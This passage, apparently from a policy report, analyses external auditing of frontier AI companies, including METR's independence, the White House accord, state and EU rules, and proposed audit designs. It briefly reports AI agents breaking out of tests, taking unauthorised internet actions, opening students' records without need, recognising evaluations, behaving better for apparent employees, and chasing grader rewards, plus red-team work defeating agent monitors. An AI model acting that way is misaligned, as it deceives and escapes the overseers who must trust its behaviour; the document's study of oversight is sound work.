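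An AI company may also want to buy the whole evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal reflects well on Goodfire's motives, but Goodfire may attract similar interest again, and a cooling-off rule for individual staff would not cover an acquisition.

### Gyges's case against METR

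Gyges argued in September 2026 that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The essay makes four main objections.

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR's disclosure of its staff's social ties to AI companies understates the problem. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to an accountant's standards. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and the histories of the firm's managers would matter too.

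Gyges also objects to the money involved, counting free tokens as payment and tracing some of METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the research centre from which METR split off. METR has mostly ended this connection, but it recently received $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

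Gyges also thinks METR is too small. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. Finally, Gyges objects that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, whereas a company cannot opt out of oversight that the law requires.

The funding objection is weaker than it looks, because METR could survive without the RAND money, which equals about a seventh of what METR raised in six months. Donors who hold shares in Anthropic but fund safety research also have mixed motives, and there is no sign that any of them asked METR to be lenient. The objection about size is partly out of date. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. Six people cannot watch everything thousands of employees do, but they don't need to if they can choose what to inspect and the company cannot predict their choice.

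The objection about personal ties is stronger. METR's general disclosure that some staff have close friends at AI companies does not help readers much unless they know whether those staff worked on the report they are reading. A statement for each assessment naming the staff with such ties would be more useful. It would also be more useful for METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, as Gyges suggests, and this would cost little compared with $71 million.

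Evidence from other industries suggests that the lack of legal authority is the most important of these objections, though Gyges calls it the least. The New York Fed's examiners worried about losing a bank's goodwill even though they had legal powers, which METR lacks.

### The best reply

Cotra's essay contains the best reply to Gyges, although it is about what evaluators should publish, not METR's friendships. She argues that if evaluators explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and tough, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. If readers could check the work, they would not need to know who had dated whom. Formal distance does not guarantee a good review, as PwC's work for Facebook and Deloitte's for Standard Chartered showed.

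This reply works well for the Hugging Face investigation. It works only partly for the November assessment, because readers could not see most of the important evidence and have to rely on METR's record instead.

These evaluators have a fairly good record. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate research completely.

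METR published two versions of that review. The first assessed the report as METR originally received it, and the second took account of changes Anthropic was planning. METR included an appendix on the differences and recommended the first version to readers. Publishing both largely solves the problem of hidden edits that affected the Hugging Face investigation, because anyone can see how the evaluators' text changed after the company responded. OpenAI's assessors could also publish both versions.

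The review also seems to have had some effect. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report along the lines the two had discussed. By August, Anthropic was publishing an estimate of partial acceleration, which METR had said was missing. Anthropic might have added this anyway as its models improved, and a better report doesn't necessarily make the company safer. But an evaluator that returns every few months can at least check whether the company has acted on its feedback.

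METR has found practical faults too. In March, one of its staff reported several new vulnerabilities after three weeks of trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. The effort they put into both tests suggests that these reviewers were not just trying to please their hosts.

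However, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in both of its reviews of automated research. In May it said that the evidence in the report was inadequate, but that other evidence showed the risk was very low. In November it again agreed that the risk was low. METR may well have been right both times. But while it has shown that it will criticize Anthropic's reasoning, it has not yet shown that it will contradict the company's conclusion, which would have far more serious consequences for both of them. If Gyges's claim is that METR cannot find or publish anything unwelcome, it is wrong, but nobody knows whether METR would call a model too dangerous to release if Anthropic disagreed.

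### What companies get in return for taking part

For its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR relied on access that several companies gave voluntarily. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. It wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

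This order lets a company learn about its faults in detail without telling its competitors, and it lets METR compare several companies that would never show one another their records. METR also designed the exercise to repeat periodically instead of waiting for a product launch, when a company is under the most pressure to hear good news. But each company saw METR's private findings before deciding what to release, so it knew what would embarrass it when it chose. METR could not compel anyone to take part, which limited how strict it could be about publication.

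Working at several companies should strengthen METR's position. If Anthropic ended its access, METR would still have its work at OpenAI, so it has less to lose by being candid with either company. But neither company depends on METR, because OpenAI has three other assessors and Anthropic has Accenture and SecureBio.

Apollo and Cotra disagree somewhat about what embedded evaluators should do with their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. Cotra replies, in effect, that companies' claims are too vague to verify and do not cover all the important questions, so evaluators should investigate more freely. PwC's reliance on Facebook's own list of controls supports Cotra, but Apollo's four claims at OpenAI are much better than such a list. Each is about whether models subvert oversight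 or whether anyone would notice, so a single clear counterexample would disprove it. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on decisions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised very little on this point.

### Evaluators as a security risk

Every outsider with access to a frontier company's secrets is another person they might be stolen from. METR is an attractive target because it works with several leading companies, and as a small nonprofit it cannot spend as much on security as they do.

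METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had already targeted it twice. In March, somebody stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried without success to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

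The risk of a leak grows with the number of evaluators. Suppose, for illustration, that each outside organisation has a 2% chance of a serious leak in any year. A company with four of them then has nearly an 8% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98⁴). This justifies some precautions, but it doesn't mean the company should have fewer evaluators, since its own thousands of employees are surely a larger risk.

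METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits what a careless or disloyal colleague could reveal. It also means few people inside METR can check the work, so METR's other experts may miss a mistake that an outside scientist would have caught.

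Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the risk of leaks by having evaluators work on site with company equipment, so secrets need not leave the building. This is sensible and removes most of the security argument for denying them access. But a company that supplies the computers may be able to see which files the evaluators open and what they search for. Managers who knew that METR was reading about a particular test could prepare their explanation before anyone asked for it. Anthropic and OpenAI could address this by letting only a small security team see the evaluators' activity logs. That team would be allowed to check for theft but not to tell the managers under review what the evaluators had been reading.

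Evaluators can also cause the kind of incident they are meant to prevent, because they run capable agents on difficult tasks. One of Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In August, METR reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone, and promised a fuller account. An outside team could check that scan, just as METR would want to check a similar one by Anthropic.

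## Proposals and rules for AI auditors, compared with the evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators they let in, and either company could end the arrangement. Governments have also begun to ask for outside review, in a White House accord, several state laws and a European code of practice. Researchers have proposed stricter designs. Nearly all the rules adopted so far let the company choose its reviewer.

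### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document dated 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It should bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

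The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on the board committee. They "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

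The order of these dates is odd, because auditors could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. The companies will write those standards themselves. A company that waited until each deadline would review its compliance on the day its standards took effect. There is also no deadline for auditors to finish their work.

The accord's best term is that the auditor reports directly to a board committee. This makes it harder for managers to mislead the committee, and the accord also makes the committee responsible for follow-up, which the companies' own agreements with evaluators mostly neglect. But managers could still persuade an auditor to soften a draft before the committee saw it, as Standard Chartered did with Deloitte. The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, don't give the auditor a right to particular records or the public a right to the findings. Each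 company also decides the auditor's pay and removal.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would probably benefit from a rule that favoured accredited assessors, but she is right about the gap. Regulators vetted the consultants in the Independent Foreclosure Review, who still used methods so different that nobody could have compared their results. Accreditation would fill only part of this gap. It can show that an auditor is competent, but PwC and Deloitte already had strong credentials when they reviewed Facebook and Standard Chartered.

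The accord has no penalty either. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls it nonbinding, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI could arguably meet the December deadline with their existing reviewers. It may have more effect at the other four companies if it leads them to admit an outside reviewer for the first time, but it gives them no reason to choose a strict one.

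### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the New York plan must describe how the company uses third parties to assess those risks. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the two laws very similar in substance. Neither law requires an audit, so a company could presumably comply by describing very little outside assessment.

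Earlier bills in both states would have gone further. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required third-party audits of developers' safeguards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The expert group that Newsom set up after the veto also recommended third-party audits. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required large developers to hire auditors to verify compliance, with annual reports to the attorney general. Neither state's final law kept the audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

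New York's RAISE Act does create an enforcement office that could support audits later. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, can issue rules, and is funded by fees on developers. The department caught Deloitte watering down its report, so it has experience with reviewers who try to please their clients.

Illinois is the first state to make audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the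 results (summary in LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

This improves on the accord because the company cannot skip the audit and the law carries penalties. A company's safety plan must also cover the risks of models it uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The company still hires the auditor, which encourages leniency, and still writes much of what the auditor checks. A frontier developer with an undemanding safety plan could pass an honest audit, as with Facebook's list of privacy controls. Illinois makes developers publish their plans, so outsiders can at least criticise a weak one. It would help if auditors had to say in each report whether the plan omitted an important risk.

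The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require outside evaluators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies that sign the Act's code of practice must also obtain independent external evaluations, including after release, at least if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

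Assessors are scarce, so the exception for companies that cannot find one is understandable, but a company that would prefer no assessor has little reason to search hard. The EU could address this by having its own AI officials confirm that nobody suitable was available. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. These experts would be more like bank examiners than anyone else in these laws, because the company would not choose them. But this power is meant for particular cases, not routine inspection.

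*An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026), an AI auditor's account of her own work, describes a university chatbot that had begun opening students' personal records without needing them. Engineers fixed the fault and kept no official record of it. The EU duty to report serious incidents would not have applied, since the chatbot was not a high-risk system and nobody was harmed. August wants companies to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and accept audits of test environments as well as products. Of these proposals, audits of test environments would have mattered most in 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of tests.

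#### The federal government

Congress has not passed an audit requirement. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the most advanced models to go through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The company would not choose the tester, which is a large improvement on the accord. But testing just before release would come too late if a model had already caused harm while in use inside the company.

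The administration already has a framework for reviewing frontier models, under an executive order of 2 June 2026, but it is voluntary and unpublished. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Bank examiners keep their findings secret, but the public knows what they can demand and what they can do to a bank that refuses. Outsiders can't judge whether the federal AI reviews deserve any trust without knowing their terms.

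### Licensing the auditors in California

California has chosen to regulate AI auditors before requiring audits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 lets a state agency register "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI models and systems. The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and says these organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

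The legislature weakened SB 813 before passing it. In January the bill would still have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). BSA, a software trade association, wrote that amendments in August removed the commission and the state's duty to develop safety standards, and made clear that no developer has to hire a verification organisation. BSA still opposed the bill as premature. OpenAI supported both laws.

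According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version of the bill would also have rewarded certified developers with a legal presumption that might protect them in a civil lawsuit. This would have created demand for auditors, but mainly for lenient ones, much as drivers in New York favoured garages that passed their cars. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

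The most useful power left in SB 813 is the state's ability to suspend or end an organisation's registration, which gives auditors a reason not to file bad reports. But Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates too, and many still reported false readings. The threat will have little effect unless the agency repeats some audits to find out which were wrong.

Timing is also a problem, because Illinois will require audits a year before California's register has to exist, and the accord's auditors are due two years before the register. The definition of a covered audit may also exclude audits under the accord, because the accord is not state law.

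### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed design comes from Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal models, computing hardware and decision-making, and would state in each report how much confidence it deserves. Some co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could do such audits, though the paper says that not every author endorses every claim.

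| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal records, staff interviews and repeated tests | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
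| 3, high | Several years | Access to any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027, and level 4 by late 2027, if investment began soon. The events of 2026 make the minimum look too low. A level 1 audit of a public OpenAI product could have been accurate without covering the internal research model. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness", but their minimum does not prevent it.

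The framework is stronger on independence than any of the laws. Lead auditors could not hold shares in the company, pay could not depend on the result, and standard contracts would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient auditor. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would assume the worst. This goes further than Transluce's right to publish OpenAI's refusals, because a refusal would count against the company in the audit's conclusion.

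The publication terms are weaker. The board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, but the company could publish its own summary if the auditor attested that it was fair. A fair summary can still put the bad news where few people will notice it. The auditor should write the summary and let the company add a reply. The framework also lets each agreement set the conditions for ending an auditor's access, so a company might still negotiate terms that make this easy.

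The proposal's best idea is a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would set standards, accredit auditors, and punish bad ones. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which is effectively a back-check. This would work better for records and test results than for judgements about risk.

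The framework also treats an audit's conclusions as temporary, to be withdrawn when the system changes enough. Otherwise, a yearly audit like the one in Illinois would quickly go out of date. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists assessments of five OpenAI models between 11 December 2025 and 9 July 2026, on average seven to eight weeks apart.

### Assessing training runs

Apollo has also called for third parties to assess training runs, not just the finished models. In July 2026 it reported that commercial reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do whatever they predict a grader will reward. If so, a fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that models have improved, or that they have become better at producing what graders reward. Testing the finished model may not distinguish between these explanations, but auditors could use training records to see when the behaviour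 changed and what the company was rewarding at the time.

Apollo also found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. In February, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator's verdicts are more credible when it is willing to withhold them, although Apollo has an interest in expanding this work because it does the work itself.

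Agreeing to assess a training run settles what the reviewer will examine, but the terms of the review could still be good or bad. The closest thing to a trial is METR's work at OpenAI, where OpenAI chose the run. It would be better if the company listed every run above a certain size and the reviewer picked from the list without warning, but this depends on the list being complete. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking how a company has used its computing power, since a large hidden run would leave some of it unaccounted for, but they admit that this is technically difficult.

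### Payment from a common pool

Brundage and colleagues discuss several ways to stop companies paying their own auditors, including an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers. They recommend more research and do not pick one. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for paying auditors from a shared pool, but the researchers there also took away the plants' choice of auditor. With a pool alone, an AI company could still choose the most agreeable firm.

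In a workable version, each developer might pay a small share of its revenue into a fund. An independent body would keep a list of qualified reviewers for each subject, such as biological risks or deception. For each review, it would draw a reviewer at random from the relevant list and pay a fixed fee that covers thorough work. A company could object to a reviewer for a stated conflict of interest, but could not propose a replacement. Drawing by subject would reduce the risk of getting the wrong specialist, but some lists would have only two or three names, making the draw fairly predictable.

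Funding is the easy part of auditing AI companies. If a level 3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing all six signatories of the accord would cost $30 million, which is less than the average corporate monitorship may cost at a single company. New York already charges developers to pay for their regulator, so a levy to pay for their auditors would not be a big change.

Insurers are a less convincing choice. They want to know the true risk, but only up to the policy's limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion disaster, so it has little reason to pay to investigate the worst cases, which are what frontier audits are mainly for.

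### A monitor appointed after an incident

A government could also impose a monitor on an AI company after a serious failure, as American prosecutors do with companies that settle criminal cases. Those monitors' usual terms would be a good starting point. Gallo and colleagues found fewer violations while such monitors were on site. No one has shown as much for reviewers invited by the company.

Finding legal grounds to impose a monitor is difficult. Prosecutors need an offence to settle, and American laws against computer crime generally require intent, so a company might not have committed a crime if its AI agents broke into another firm's systems without any employee intending it. A new law could instead let a regulator appoint a monitor after any incident above a stated level of harm, without proving guilt. August's legal deadline for reporting incidents would then be essential, because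 the regulator would rely on those reports to learn of failures.

The law would need to improve on corporate monitorships. Regulators should choose the monitor, because prosecutors normally pick from the company's list. The monitor should have technical staff and publish at least a short statement of results. Only a court or an independent agency should be able to end the appointment early. Boeing's plea deal would have given it a monitor, but after a change of administration it got a consultant instead. Even with these changes, the benefits might fade once the monitor left, and a monitor appointed after a disaster comes too late to prevent it. This proposal is better as an addition to regular audits than as a replacement.

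### Too few auditors and no settled standard

All these plans need people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside evaluation of frontier AI, more than 100 of them at the UK AI Security Institute. If there were 300, and each of the accord's six companies needed a team of 20, the audits would need 40% of them.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. That seems too strict. The NTSB does not employ a specialist on every part of every aircraft, and BP's panel found serious faults without having an expert for every job at the company. A lead auditor could bring in specialists as needed, and Brundage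 and colleagues suggest training academics to increase the supply. Increasing it too fast could weaken audits, because factory auditors with less training reported fewer violations. It would be sensible to require thorough audits of the few leading companies first.

Krywko also reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. That is a good reason to doubt any certificate an auditor issues next month, but it does not justify waiting. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has already produced a standard on conflicts of interest, access and limits on publication, though it does not specify how safe a model should be. Regulators could begin by requiring every auditor to sample the same kinds of record and ask the same core questions, but leave each one free to pursue anything unexpected. The foreclosure review shows the problems caused by setting such requirements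 after the work has begun.

Models may also behave differently for auditors, which is a harder problem. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce kept the task the same and changed the user's apparent identity. Models were somewhat more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI company employee, though the effects were small on average. An embedded evaluator who uses an employee's account could therefore see slightly better behavior than the public does. Chiodo proposes sampling models' behavior when they have no cues that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling does not help anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor could sample behavior and also try to anticipate new problems, since the two serve different purposes.

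### Leaks and the cost to research

Auditors who work for several companies could carry secrets from one to another, even unintentionally. Businesses considering a merger handle the same risk with "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would give an advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar teams for AI, along with sealed computer systems that prevent auditors from taking data out and the company from watching their tests. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models. For now, having a few named people work on-site is a more realistic protection.

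Cost is a weak objection to auditing large companies. New York counts a frontier developer as large if its revenue is at least $500 million a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of that. Smaller developers might struggle to pay, which is a reason to set a threshold for requiring audits or to base fees on revenue.

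Audits take up senior researchers' time, which is scarcer than money. An auditor who interviews the people running a training run takes them away from it, and a company that has to wait for approval may fall behind a rival that does not. The evidence on whether oversight slows companies down is mixed. Banks that got extra attention from supervisors did not grow more slowly. Companies applied for fewer patents after corporate monitorships, but that finding is fairly weak. Applying the same duty to every leading company would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, which is an argument for a law over a voluntary accord. A law would not help against developers in countries without one.

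### The proposals side by side

"Open" means that the rule or proposal leaves the matter to the company, to a contract or to later decisions.

| Rule or proposal | Appointment | Pay | Access | Reporting | Publication | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company | Open | Open | Board committee | Open | Open |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No duty to have an auditor | Open | Open | Open | Company describes its use of third parties | Open |
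| Illinois act, from 2028 | Company, every year | Company hires the auditor | Set by law | Set by law | Set by law | Open |
| EU code of practice | Company, if it can find a qualified assessor | Open | Varies with the evaluation | Varies with the evaluation | Varies with the evaluation | Open |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Company, if it wants an audit; register by 2029 | Open | Open | Open | Open | State can end a registration |
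| Brundage and colleagues, level 2 | Company, on standard terms | Not tied to the result | Records, systems and staff | Board, executives and sometimes regulators | Summary that the auditor calls fair | Set in each agreement |
| Brundage and colleagues, level 3 | Several accredited auditors | Not the company | Any system, process or decision | Oversight body gets the full report | Summary that the auditor calls fair | Engagement lasts several years |
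| Training-run assessment, as at OpenAI | Company | No fee to METR | Model versions from several stages | Open | Company can redact | Company decides on renewal |
| Common pool with random assignment | Independent body | Levy on developers | Open | Open | Open | Independent body |
| Monitor after an incident | Government | Company, within an approved budget | Set by the order | Government | Short public statement | Court or independent agency |
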